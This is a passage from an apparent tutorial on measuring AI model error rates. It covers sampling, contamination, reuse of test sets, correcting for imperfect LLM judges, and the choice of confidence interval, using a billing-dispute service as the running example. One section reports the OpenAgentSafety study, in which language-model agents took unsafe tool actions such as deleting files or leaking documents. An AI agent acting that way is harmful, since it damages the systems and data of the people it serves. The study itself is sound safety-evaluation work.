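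With 200 labels from a collection of 50,000 reviews, simple random sampling found 22 errors on average, while DeepEST found 76 and stratified sampling 79 when they used confidence to choose reviews. Simple random sampling still gave some of the most accurate estimates on that collection. Most of the other methods were only slightly less accurate, but simple random sampling often beat stratified sampling by a statistically significant margin.

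The stratified method probably did badly because it gave more tests to strata in which the model's confidence varied widely, as a stand-in for strata in which errors were hard to predict. Confidence varies little among reviews that are easy for the model, so this large group would receive few tests, like the routine disputes in the last row of the table. For a tester who wants only the error rate, simple random sampling is hard to beat without a good clue to which inputs will cause errors. DeepEST is more attractive to a tester who also wants errors to learn from, since it exposed more than three times as many.

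### Users missing from the log

All these methods can estimate the error rate only for the collection they draw from. A log may omit customers who refused to have their conversations stored, who used an app that kept no records, or who gave up before the service replied. Drawing a larger sample from the log neither reveals nor fixes this gap. Testers can find it by comparing the log with a separate count, such as the number of customers billed in each region.

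If they know the size of the gap, they can also calculate how much it could change the error rate. Suppose that 5% of disputes are missing and the error rate in the log is 2%. The overall rate is then at least 0.95 × 2% = 1.9%, if the missing disputes contain no errors, and at most 6.9%, if all of them do. The billing company's threshold was 2.5%, so even a perfect count of the errors in this log would not show whether the service meets it. The company would need a separate sample of the missing customers, or a good reason to think they resemble the others.

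### Test inputs that the model has already seen

Contamination occurs when test inputs, or close copies of them, appear in the training data. If a model's error rate on new inputs is 8%, but a tenth of the test inputs are copies that it answers perfectly from memory, its measured error rate will be 7.2%. Barz and Denzler (2020) found in *Do We Train on Test Data?* that 3.3% of the test images in CIFAR-10 and 10% in CIFAR-100, two widely used collections of small photographs, had duplicates in the training set.

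Testers with access to the training data can search it for text that matches the test inputs, or for similar images, then compare the error rates on inputs with and without a match. A much lower rate on the matched inputs suggests memorisation, although these inputs may also be easier because they are common. Matched inputs make the estimate wrong when they are more common in the test than in use. If customers often ask a question that appears in the training data, a random sample should include it as often as they ask it.

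Outsiders usually cannot do this search for a language model trained on much of the web, so evaluators keep their questions private instead. Scale AI did this with DualChem, 600 chemistry questions it developed with a centre at NIST. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the company's head of policy said models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. Testing a model on another company's servers means sending that company the questions, so they stay private only if the company doesn't keep them.

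### Reusing one test set

A test set can also lose its value without any copying, when developers use it to choose among models. Suppose ten models all have a true error rate of 8%, and each is tested on 1,000 inputs. If their errors are independent, the lowest of the ten observed rates will be about 6.7% on average. A developer who picks that model and reports its score will understate its error rate, because it scored best only by chance. On a fresh sample, its observed rate would return to about 8%.

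The union bound limits how large this effect can be. For one model that the developer fixed before the test, a result called Hoeffding's inequality shows that the chance of the observed rate missing the true rate by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²), where n is the number of independent test inputs. The chance that at least one of several things happens is no more than the sum of their separate chances. With k models, the chance that any observed rate misses by more than ε is therefore at most 2k · e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to 5% and solving for ε gives

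ε = √( ln(40k) / (2n) ).

With 10,000 test inputs, the margin is 1.4 percentage points for one model, 2.3 for a thousand models and 3.0 for a million. It grows slowly because it depends on the number of models, k, only through a logarithm.

This calculation requires the developer to fix all the models before seeing any scores, but developers usually test a model, look at its score and design the next one accordingly. Even if they learned only whether each new model beat the last, a thousand rounds could lead to any of about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ models, depending on the results. The bound has to cover all of them, which raises the margin for 10,000 inputs to almost 19 points.

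In practice, reusing test data has done much less damage than that. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, shows entrants their scores on one part of the test data during a competition and uses another part for the final ranking. For *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues compared the two scores in more than a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test images for two benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell on the new images, but the models ranked in nearly the same order, and those that had gained most on the old images also gained on the new ones. If the gains had come from reuse, they should have shrunk or disappeared on the new images.

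One likely reason is that models built for the same task make many of the same mistakes, so a thousand of them offer far fewer than a thousand independent chances of a good score by luck. These studies cover only the choice among models, so they don't show that test scores are reliable for a language model that has read the test questions during training. Developers who need a dependable final error estimate can avoid both problems by setting aside a second random sample and using it once, after they have chosen the model.

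### Tests on sequestered data

On 27 July 2026, NIST (2026) announced a programme that keeps the test data out of developers' hands altogether. In its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, or AITE, organisations supply original data that nobody else can obtain, and developers volunteer models for NIST to run on it. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three initial tests, all of which combine text and images:

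- reading measurements from quantum dots, tiny semiconductor devices that confine single electrons (641 trials)
- checking variants in human genomes (10,000 trials)
- recognising public-safety events (3,000 trials)

Only the genome test uses an average error rate as its score. If its trials were independent random draws, the standard error would be at most half a percentage point. According to the NIST (2026) road map, the programme started with results from a single model, and the first phase will add only a few more models and tests. NIST plans to publish a measure of uncertainty with each score.

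Sequestering the test data guards against contamination, but developers who submit one model after another and see each score could still adapt their models to the test. The data also represents only the work it came from. NIST's *FAQs* warn that results on these tasks should not be expected to resemble results on new data and tasks. The results are most useful to the organisation that supplied the data, provided that it drew the data at random from its own work.

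## Deciding which outputs are errors

After the model answers the sampled inputs, a judge decides which answers are errors. Zhao distinguishes a failure from the judgement about it, because any judge can miss failures or mark acceptable outputs as failures. A larger sample does not remove the resulting bias, just as it did not for the judge that missed one error in four.

The labels that serve as a benchmark's answer key can be wrong. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimates that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average across ten widely used test sets, and at least 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The researchers used software to pick out suspicious labels and asked people to check them. They published corrected labels, but scores calculated with the old ones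 still include the mistakes. If 6% of the labels are wrong, a model that classifies every photograph correctly will have a measured error rate of 6%.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Two numbers describe a judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts. Sensitivity is the share of real errors that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that it passes. Write p for the true error rate and f for the share of outputs flagged. Every flagged output is either a real error or a false alarm, so

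f = p · sensitivity + (1 − p) · (1 − specificity).

Solving for p gives

p = (f + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 to calculate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2025) applies it to language models that judge other models. The paper estimates the share of correct answers instead of errors, which swaps the meanings of sensitivity and specificity.

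Suppose a model judge flags 5% of 10,000 conversations from the billing service, and that its sensitivity is 0.80 and its specificity 0.97. Then

p = (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.77 = 2.6%.

The service made about 260 errors. The judge flagged 208 of them and missed 52. It also flagged 292 of the 9,740 acceptable conversations, so most of its flags were false alarms. The uncorrected rate is twice the company's threshold of 2.5%, but the corrected rate is only just above it.

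Misses lower the measured error rate and false alarms raise it. With this judge, they cancel out when the true error rate is 13%, and at any lower rate the judge flags too many outputs. A measured rate can therefore be nearly right even when many verdicts are wrong. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a model judge to check whether items recommended by language models were in a catalogue. The judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, but these moved the measured rate by only 4 percentage points.

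### Low error rates and uncertain judges

If the billing service made no errors, this judge would still flag 3% of its conversations. At a true error rate of 0.5%, it would flag 3.4%, so the estimate would depend on a difference of 0.4 percentage points.

Testers do not know the 3.0% exactly, because they estimate the judge's specificity from outputs that people have labelled. In the example with 5% flagged, a specificity of 0.98 would raise the corrected rate from 2.6% to 3.8%. A specificity of 0.96 would lower it to 1.3%, and 0.94 would make it negative. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* reports that three of the four corrected rates on MovieLens, a collection of film data, fell below zero with only three labels from which to estimate specificity.

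*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier to judge whether pairs of comments by different reviewers were similar. The classifier's specificity was 91/94, or 0.968, so the researchers set the corrected rate of similar pairs to zero whenever it flagged fewer than 3.2% of pairs as similar. A corrected rate of zero shows only that false positives could account for all the flagged pairs.

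A confidence interval has to allow for uncertainty about the judge as well as the sample. Write Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity. If the judge scores n outputs, and people separately label m₀ acceptable outputs and m₁ errors to measure how well it does, Lee and colleagues give

standard error = √( f(1 − f)/n + (1 − p)² · Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² · Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ) / (Se + Sp − 1).

In the billing example, treating the judge's sensitivity and specificity as exact gives a standard error of 0.28 percentage points and a 95% interval of 2.0% to 3.2%. If sensitivity and specificity were estimated from 50 errors and 200 acceptable conversations, the standard error is 1.56 points and the interval runs from below zero to 5.7%. Uncertainty about specificity accounts for about 95% of the variance, so running the judge on a million more conversations would barely narrow the interval. Labelling 2,000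 acceptable conversations instead of 200 would reduce the standard error to 0.59 points.

The denominator, Se + Sp − 1, is called Youden's J. It equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags acceptable outputs as often as real errors. As J approaches 0, the standard error grows without limit.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another method estimates the judge's overall bias directly, without estimating its sensitivity and specificity. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced it for combining a few trusted labels with many predictions from a model. For an error rate, it has four steps:

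1. Run the judge on a large random sample of outputs and calculate the share it flags.
2. Draw a smaller random sample from the same source, ask people to label it, and run the judge on it too.
3. In the smaller sample, subtract the error rate that people found from the share that the judge flagged. The difference estimates the judge's bias.
4. Subtract that difference from the flagged share in the large sample.

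Suppose the judge flags 5.0% of 10,000 conversations. In another 500, people find errors in 15 (3.0%) and the judge flags 28 (5.6%). The judge's estimated bias is 2.6 percentage points, so the estimated error rate is 5.0% − 2.6% = 2.4%. This is lower than the 3.0% that people found because the judge flagged a larger share of the small sample than of the large one, which suggests that the small sample contained more errors by chance.

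The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, because the formula adds the judge's expected flagged share once and subtracts it once, so it cancels out. But a bad judge can make the estimate less precise. Much of the uncertainty comes from conversations on which the judge and the people disagree, and when errors are rare, these disagreements can outnumber the errors.

*PPI++* (2023) addresses this problem by giving the judge an adjustable weight, λ:

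estimate = human error rate in the small sample + λ · (flagged share in the large sample − flagged share in the small sample).

With λ = 0 the estimate does not use the judge, and with λ = 1 it is ordinary prediction-powered inference. The method chooses λ from the data to make the variance small.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the variance of each estimate and proves that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator. The table applies the paper's formulas to a true error rate of 2.6%, with 500 human labels and 10,000 further outputs scored only by the judge. The standard errors are in percentage points.

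| Method | Sensitivity 0.80, specificity 0.97 | Sensitivity 0.95, specificity 0.998 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.08 | 0.32 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 0.59 | 0.29 |

With the weaker judge, a tester who used the Rogan–Gladen estimator or ordinary prediction-powered inference would have done better to ignore the judge. PPI++ with the weaker judge makes the 500 human labels as informative as about 715 would be without a judge, and with the stronger judge as informative as about 3,000. The judge's specificity matters most here because almost all the outputs are acceptable, so even a small false-alarm rate makes it flag many of them as errors.

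Lee and colleagues looked for judges that could beat human labels when used with the Rogan–Gladen estimator. None of the seven they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two models' answers, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier task. By their formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85% on both when half the outputs are errors, and about 98% when 2.6% are.

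For PPI++, Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, offers a simpler test based on ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's scores and people's. With m human labels among N scored outputs,

effective sample size = m / (1 − ρ²(1 − m/N)).

Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and advises against using a judge below 0.2. The weaker billing judge, at 0.32, falls between the two. The gain also depends on the number of outputs that only the judge has scored. With 30 human labels among 300 outputs, a judge with a ρ² of 0.4 adds the equivalent of only 17 human labels.

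### Reusing a correction for another model

The Rogan–Gladen estimator has a practical advantage over prediction-powered inference when the error rate changes, because testers can reuse their measurements of a judge's sensitivity and specificity if those stay the same. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased when the labelled set and the test set had different error rates, while prediction-powered inference became biased.

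However, a judge's sensitivity and specificity may differ between the models it evaluates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the biology questions of the MMLU-Pro benchmark, with Mistral Large as the judge. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judge's uncorrected verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. The judge's Youden's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. A Rogan–Gladen correction that used the same sensitivity and specificity for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points.

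The correction made the comparison worse because it divided a mismatch between the models by a small J. Measuring the judge separately on each model gave an interval more than 100 points wide. PPI++ put Gemma ahead by 14.9 points, but its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 still did not contain the true difference. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and weakening the claim when J is low or differs between models.

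The same problem can arise within one model if the judge is more accurate on some kinds of output than on others. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a version of its method that allows the judge's accuracy to vary between groups of outputs.

### How far judges, rules and people disagree

The choice of judge can greatly change the measured error rate. In *OPENAGENTSAFETY*, Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues (2025) gave seven language models 356 tasks that involved tools such as a web browser and a file system. A rule for each task checked the final state of the computer for damage, such as a deleted file or a leaked document. A second judge, the model GPT-4.1, reviewed the record of each run for unsafe behaviour, including unsafe actions that failed.

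On tasks where the model reached a point at which it could do harm, GPT-4.1, acting as the judge, classified 73% of the attempts by OpenAI's o3-mini as unsafe, the highest rate among the seven models. The rules classified 32% as unsafe, the lowest rate. Part of this gap arises because the rules count only completed damage, but the judge also missed damage that the rules detected. For Claude Sonnet 4, both methods gave a rate of 49%, although in 15% of tasks the judge called an attempt safe when the rules had found harm. The judge must therefore have called about as many attempts unsafe when the rules had found no harm.

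To check the model judge, GPT-4.1, two experts labelled 100 randomly chosen attempts by GPT-4o, and agreed with each other 94% of the time. People classified 72% of the attempts as unsafe, while GPT-4.1 classified 36% as unsafe. GPT-4.1 often misclassified a minor technical problem as a failure to reach the dangerous part of the task. It also missed cases in which the model carried out an unsafe request without explicitly agreeing to it. A smaller judge trained for the purpose classified 82% as unsafe, which is closer to the human figure, but its labels still differed from the human labels on 26% of attempts.

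Arawjo shows how such mistakes can make a difference appear where none exists. Six language models from six providers graded 860 essays by students learning English, and Arawjo averaged their scores. Trained human raters had already graded every essay, and their grades showed no significant difference between the four topics, but the averaged model scores did (p = 0.0002). A researcher who checked 30 essays per topic against the human grades would have found a Cohen's kappa of 0.66, which by convention counts as "substantial" agreement. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

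After a correction based on prediction-powered inference, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 random choices of the essays to check, and the corrected difference was significant in 5% of them, about the rate expected at the usual threshold when there is no real difference. In simulations with graded scores, the risk of a false finding was often highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, probably because a consistent judge's scores have little random noise to obscure a small bias.

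### Auditing a judge

The number of outputs that people need to label depends on the precision required. At an error rate of 2.6%, a standard error of half a percentage point requires about 1,010 human labels without a judge, or about 710 with PPI++ and 10,000 further outputs scored by the weaker billing judge. With the stronger judge the calculation gives about 140, but a sample that small would include only three or four errors, too few to show how many the judge misses. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for planning such studies.

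Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition in a study and sets 15 as the absolute minimum. These samples are too small when errors are rare. At an error rate of 2.6%, a random sample of 30 outputs contains no errors 45% of the time. If the judge and the human labellers agree on every output in a small audit, the correction treats the judge as perfect. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary outputs to the labelled set, one that the judge wrongly flags and one that it wrongly passes, and disclosing that they were added.

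Testers should choose the outputs at random and include some that the judge passed. An audit of flagged outputs alone can find false alarms but not misses, and in the billing example 52 of the 260 errors are among the 9,500 conversations that the judge passed. One option is to treat flagged and passed conversations as two strata, label 250 of each, and weight the results:

estimated error rate = 0.05 · (error rate among flagged) + 0.95 · (error rate among passed).

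This gives a standard error of about 0.48 percentage points, compared with 0.59 for PPI++ on 500 conversations drawn regardless of the verdict. The figure is rough, because 250 passed conversations would probably contain only one or two errors.

People should label the outputs without seeing the judge's verdicts. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* showed the verdicts, which, as the paper acknowledges, makes people more likely to agree with the judge. Testers also need a separate set of outputs for improving the judge. If they rewrite its instructions after looking at its mistakes on the audited outputs, the judge will do better on those outputs than on the rest, and the correction will be too small.

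Adding more judges does not replace human labels, because averaging removes only the mistakes that differ from judge to judge, not the ones they share. Arawjo's six models together scored essays on one topic 0.15 points too high on a five-point scale, and comparing the models only with one another could not have revealed this. Likewise, judges that all accept a confident but false statement that a dispute is settled will agree perfectly on the wrong answer.

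Human auditors can also share a bias with each other or with the model judge. An audit corrects the judge's verdicts to match the human labels, so any mistakes in those labels remain in the corrected rate. For the billing service, auditors should therefore check the account records to see whether each dispute was settled, not rely on how convincing the conversation sounds.

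## Computing an interval from the observed errors

Testers try the billing service on 400 randomly drawn disputes, and auditors find severe errors in 12, an observed error rate of 3.0%. Several methods give a 95% interval from that count, and their results differ most when the sample is small and contains no errors.

| Method | 12 errors in 400 | 0 errors in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 1.3% to 4.7% | 0% to 0% |
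| Wilson | 1.7% to 5.2% | 0% to 16.1% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 1.6% to 5.2% | 0% to 16.8% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 1.7% to 5.2% | 0.1% to 16.1% |
| Hoeffding | 0% to 9.8% | 0% to 30.4% |

In the formulas below, n is the number of tests, k is the number of errors, p̂ = k/n is the observed error rate, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. All five methods assume the verdicts are correct and the tests are independent.

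### Five methods

The normal approximation, also called the Wald interval, is

p̂ ± z · √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n ).

The Wald interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent draws varies around the true average in a bell-shaped curve, and it calculates the standard error from the observed rate in place of the true rate. If 20 tests produce no errors, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. Yet a model with a true error rate of 10% would make no errors in 20 tests 12% of the time.

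The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error from each candidate for the true rate. It contains every rate p for which the observed rate is at most z standard errors away:

(p̂ − p)² ≤ z² · p(1 − p) / n.

Solving this quadratic for p gives the two ends:

( p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / (1 + z²/n).

For 12 errors in 400, the 95% Wilson interval for the true error rate is 1.72% to 5.17%. The observed 3.0% is 1.96 standard errors from each end, where the standard error is 0.65 percentage points if the true rate is 1.72% and 1.11 points if it is 5.17%. The interval extends further above 3.0% than below because the number of errors varies more at the higher rate. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) uses Wilson intervals because many of its observed rates are close to zero. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*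 (2026) recommends them for success rates based on only a few attempts at each task.

A shortcut by Agresti and Coull gives almost the same result. It adds two imaginary errors and two imaginary successes to the observed counts, then uses the normal approximation. For example, 12 errors in 400 tests become 14 in 404, which gives a 95% interval of 1.7% to 5.2%.

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the exact probability of each possible error count instead of a bell curve. Its upper end is the true rate at which 12 or fewer errors in 400 would have a probability of 2.5%, and its lower end is the rate at which 12 or more would. With no errors, the upper end simplifies to 1 − 0.025^(1/n), as *Scoring What Matters* (2026) notes. The interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, and usually more often, because error counts are whole numbers and the method cannot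 achieve exactly 95%.

The Bayesian interval starts from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each error rate was before the test. With a uniform prior, every rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible. The plausibility of each rate p is then multiplied by the probability of the observed count at that rate, which is proportional to p^k · (1 − p)^(n−k). The result is a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1, here 13 and 389, and the interval is its middle 95%. Given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in this interval, a guarantee that confidence intervals do not provide.

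The prior matters most in small tests. An analyst who expects an error rate of about 1% might use a Beta prior with parameters 1 and 99. For 12 errors in 400, this prior changes the interval from 1.7–5.2% to 1.4–4.2%. For 0 errors in 20, it lowers the upper end from 16.1% to 3.1%, so most of the apparent evidence for a low error rate comes from the prior.

Hoeffding's inequality makes the weakest assumptions. It applies to any independent scores between 0 and 1, including partial marks, and requires neither a bell curve nor a large sample. The proof considers the exponential of t times the total excess of the scores over their averages, for some positive number t. Because each score lies between 0 and 1, the average value of this exponential is at most e^(nt²/8). The chance that the mean score exceeds its expected value by at least ε is therefore at most e^(nt²/8 − tnε). Choosing t = 4ε makes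 this e^(−2nε²), and doubling it to allow for misses in both directions gives the bound used earlier for reused test sets. For a single model, the 95% interval is

p̂ ± √( ln 40 / (2n) ).

For 400 tests, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 6.8 percentage points, whatever the observed error rate. At an error rate of 3%, that is four times the margin from the normal approximation, because the inequality does not account for the smaller variance when errors are rare.

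For the billing service's acceptance rule, the testers need only an upper bound, so they can put the whole 5% on one side. The Wilson formula with z = 1.645 then gives an upper bound of 4.7%, well above the 2.5% threshold. Ray and Thakkar note in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) that Wilson and Hoeffding bounds are valid only for a sample size fixed in advance, so testers who keep checking results as they arrive need a different kind of interval.

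The number of tests, n, includes only tests in which the error could have occurred. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) gives the example of 2,000 texts, 300 of which contain the content a classifier is meant to detect. If the classifier detects 264 of those 300, the interval for the share it detects must use n = 300, not 2,000.

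### How often the intervals contain the true rate

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these methods on simulated data, for which the true accuracy is known. (CLT is the central limit theorem.) They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1. For each accuracy, they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 tests in all. They counted how often each method's interval contained the true accuracy.

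At 100 questions, 95% normal intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to the stated confidence at every sample size, while Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. The researchers recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals. They also show that in real results from a 20-question test, some normal intervals extended outside the range 0 to 100% and others had zero width.

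The 92.5% is an average over all accuracies, and the normal approximation does much worse when errors are rare. If the true error rate is 3%, about 19% of samples of 100 contain at most one error, and the normal interval then lies entirely below 3%. A few samples contain so many errors that the interval lies entirely above 3%, so its coverage is about 80%. The Wilson interval's coverage here is 97%.

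The simulation also gave the Bayesian method an advantage because the researchers drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method used as its prior. Under that condition, a Bayesian interval automatically has the right average coverage. When they drew the accuracies from narrower distributions, the Bayesian intervals were too wide in small tests, but less so in larger ones. The result for Wilson intervals is more persuasive because they do not use a prior.

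Wilson intervals do not guarantee 95% coverage at every error rate. With 400 tests and a true error rate just under 0.044%, coverage falls to about 84%. The other 16% of samples contain one or more errors, which puts the lower end of the interval above the true rate. These intervals make the service look worse than it is, so the misses matter little to someone who needs an upper bound.

Many evaluators use the bootstrap instead, which draws new samples from the observed results, with replacement, and takes the middle 95% of the resulting error rates. If the observed results contain 0 errors in 20, every new sample also contains none, so the interval is 0% to 0%. In Anglin's simulations, which used up to 250 independent texts, the simplest bootstrap and the normal approximation were the least accurate methods. Arawjo recommends Wilson intervals for a single error rate measured on 15 to 100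 tests and strongly advises against the bootstrap for fewer than 100.

Miller also considers the bootstrap unnecessary in most cases, but prefers the normal approximation. The main advantage of the normal approximation is flexibility, because the central limit theorem applies to partial marks as well as right-or-wrong verdicts, and the standard error is easy to adapt to related questions or to a comparison of two models. Bowyer and colleagues agree that the method works when a benchmark has thousands of independent questions, but argue that the alternatives are as easy to use and perform no worse on large samples. They deliberately give no exact sample size above which the normal approximation is safe.

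The number of errors is a better guide than the number of tests to whether the normal and Wilson intervals will agree. With 120 errors in 4,000 tests, they differ by less than 0.05 percentage points at either end. With 4 errors in 4,000 tests, the normal interval is 0.002% to 0.198%, while the Wilson interval is 0.039% to 0.257%. Someone who has to show that the error rate is below 0.2% would therefore pass with the normal interval but fail with the Wilson interval.

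### Related trials

A user who phrases one billing dispute confusingly will probably phrase the next one confusingly too. If the service makes an error in one of this user's disputes, it is more likely to make an error in the others, so the testers learn less from ten disputes from one user than from ten disputes from different users. The correlation r measures this dependence. It is 0 when the outcomes of a user's disputes are unrelated and 1 when the service always handles either all of a user's disputes correctly or none of them.

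The effect on the standard error follows from adding variances. Each outcome has variance v = p(1 − p), and each pair of outcomes from the same user has covariance rv. A group of m outcomes has m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, counting each pair in both orders, so the number of errors in the group has variance

mv + m(m − 1)rv = mv · (1 + (m − 1)r).

Suppose a user contributes m outcomes, each with variance v, and any two have correlation r. The variance of their sum is mv(1 + (m − 1)r), compared with mv if the outcomes were uncorrelated. The factor 1 + (m − 1)r is called the design effect. If different users are independent and each contributes m outcomes, the variance of the overall error rate grows by the same factor. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

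Suppose 200 users each contribute ten responses, and errors in responses from the same user have a correlation of 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 2,000 responses carry as much information as 2,000 / 3.7, or about 540, independent ones. If 60 of the responses contain errors, a Wilson interval with n = 2,000 runs from 2.3% to 3.8%. With n = 540 and the same observed rate of 3%, it runs from 1.9% to 4.8%. Collecting more responses from the same 200 users would help only a little, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 200 / 0.3, or about 667.

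Testers do not need to know r in advance. Miller recommends the clustered standard error, which estimates the effect of dependence from the data and allows groups of different sizes. For each group, add up the differences between its scores and the overall average, then square the total. The standard error is

√( sum of the squared group totals ) / n.

If a group's errors occur together, its differences add up instead of cancelling, and its squared total is large. Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors on results from Anthropic's models. DROP and RACE-H contain several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM contains the same mathematics questions in several languages. The last two columns below are calculated from Miller's figures.

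| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 9.3 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 3.5 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 1.2 | about 2,890 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but provides about a third as much information about the average score. An analyst who ignored the groups would report an interval for DROP that was a third as wide as it should be.

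The 12 errors in 400 disputes may also be dependent, which the total count does not show. Suppose the disputes came from 40 users with ten each. If 12 users had one error each, the clustered standard error is 0.72 percentage points, slightly below the ordinary 0.85. If two users had six errors each, it rises to 2.07 points, and the normal interval runs from below zero to 7.1%. The effective sample size in that case is only 68, and using it in the Wilson formula gives an interval of 0.8% to 10.2%. This interval is still rough, because the estimate of the dependence comes mostly from two users.

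Bowyer and colleagues tested the clustered standard error on simulated groups of questions, each with its own accuracy. In small samples, neither the ordinary nor the clustered normal interval achieved its stated coverage. Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals also failed when they treated the questions as independent. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups worked at every sample size. It draws thousands of possible combinations of overall accuracy and variation between groups, then gives more weight to those that make the observed results more probable.

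The simulated dependence was strong, with an average correlation of about 0.6 by the study's formula. The data came from the same kind of model that the Bayesian method assumed, so the study does not show how well the method handles groups that vary in other ways. The results do show that the clustered standard error needs many groups as well as many questions. Anglin likewise found that intervals for several texts by the same person were accurate only after adjusting both the sample size and the degrees of freedom. The second adjustment replaces 1.96 with a larger multiplier when there are few groups. Setting the degrees of freedom to the number of groups minus one, a common choice, gives a multiplier of 2.26 for ten groups and 1.97 for 200.

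### More answers or more inputs

Repeated answers to one question also form a group. Collecting more of them reduces only the prediction noise in a model's answers, while adding new questions also reduces the data noise.

If B is again the variance between questions and W the average variance between answers to the same question, two answers to one question have a correlation of

r = B / (B + W).

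In Miller's example of evenly spread difficulty, B is 1/12 and W is 1/6, so r is one third. If a tester can collect 1,200 answers, asking 1,200 questions once each gives a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. Asking 200 questions six times each gives a design effect of 1 + 5/3 = 2.7, an effective sample size of 450 and a standard error of 2.4 points. New questions are therefore better than repeated ones if they cost no more. If the tester has only 200 questions, asking each six times instead of once reduces the variance by five ninths.

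The value of repeats depends on how the errors are distributed across disputes. A service with a 3% error rate might always fail on the same 3% of disputes, in which case r is 1 and a repeat adds no information. Or it might fail 3% of the time on every dispute, in which case r is 0 and a repeat is as informative as a new dispute. Since testers rarely know which case is closer, they should average the scored answers to each dispute, then calculate the standard error from those averages. Treating every answer as an independent trial would make the interval too narrow for any claim about disputes outside the test.

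For multiple-choice questions that a model answers with a single token, testers can remove prediction noise by scoring the probability the model gives to the right answer. Miller advises against removing it by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses tokens. In a version of the example with true-or-false questions, a temperature of zero makes the model always give its more probable answer. This removes the prediction noise but triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance is then the same as for one answer per question at the normal temperature, and repeating the questions can no longer reduce it. A lower temperature can also change the error rate itself, and testers would then be measuring a version of the service that customers do not use.

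### Two models on the same inputs

Two models often find the same inputs difficult. If both answer the same sample, testers can subtract one model's score from the other's on each input, which cancels much of the variation in difficulty. The paired standard error is the standard deviation of these differences divided by √n. If b inputs cause an error only in the first model and c only in the second, it equals

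√( b + c − (c − b)²/n ) / n.

Suppose the first model makes 12 errors on 400 inputs and the second makes 20 on the same inputs, with ten inputs that both get wrong. The difference in error rate is 2.0 percentage points. Treating the samples as independent gives a standard error of 1.38 points and an interval from −0.7 to 4.7, which does not settle which model is better. Pairing uses the inputs that only the first model gets wrong (b = 2) and those that only the second gets wrong (c = 10), and gives a standard error of 0.86 points and an interval from 0.3 to 3.7.

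Wang shows how much pairing and repeated answers can help on HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems. Without either technique, two typical models with accuracies near 50% must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Either technique alone reduces this to about 8 points, and both together reduce it to between 2 and 4. Repeated answers help so much because prediction noise usually exceeds data noise in a paired comparison.

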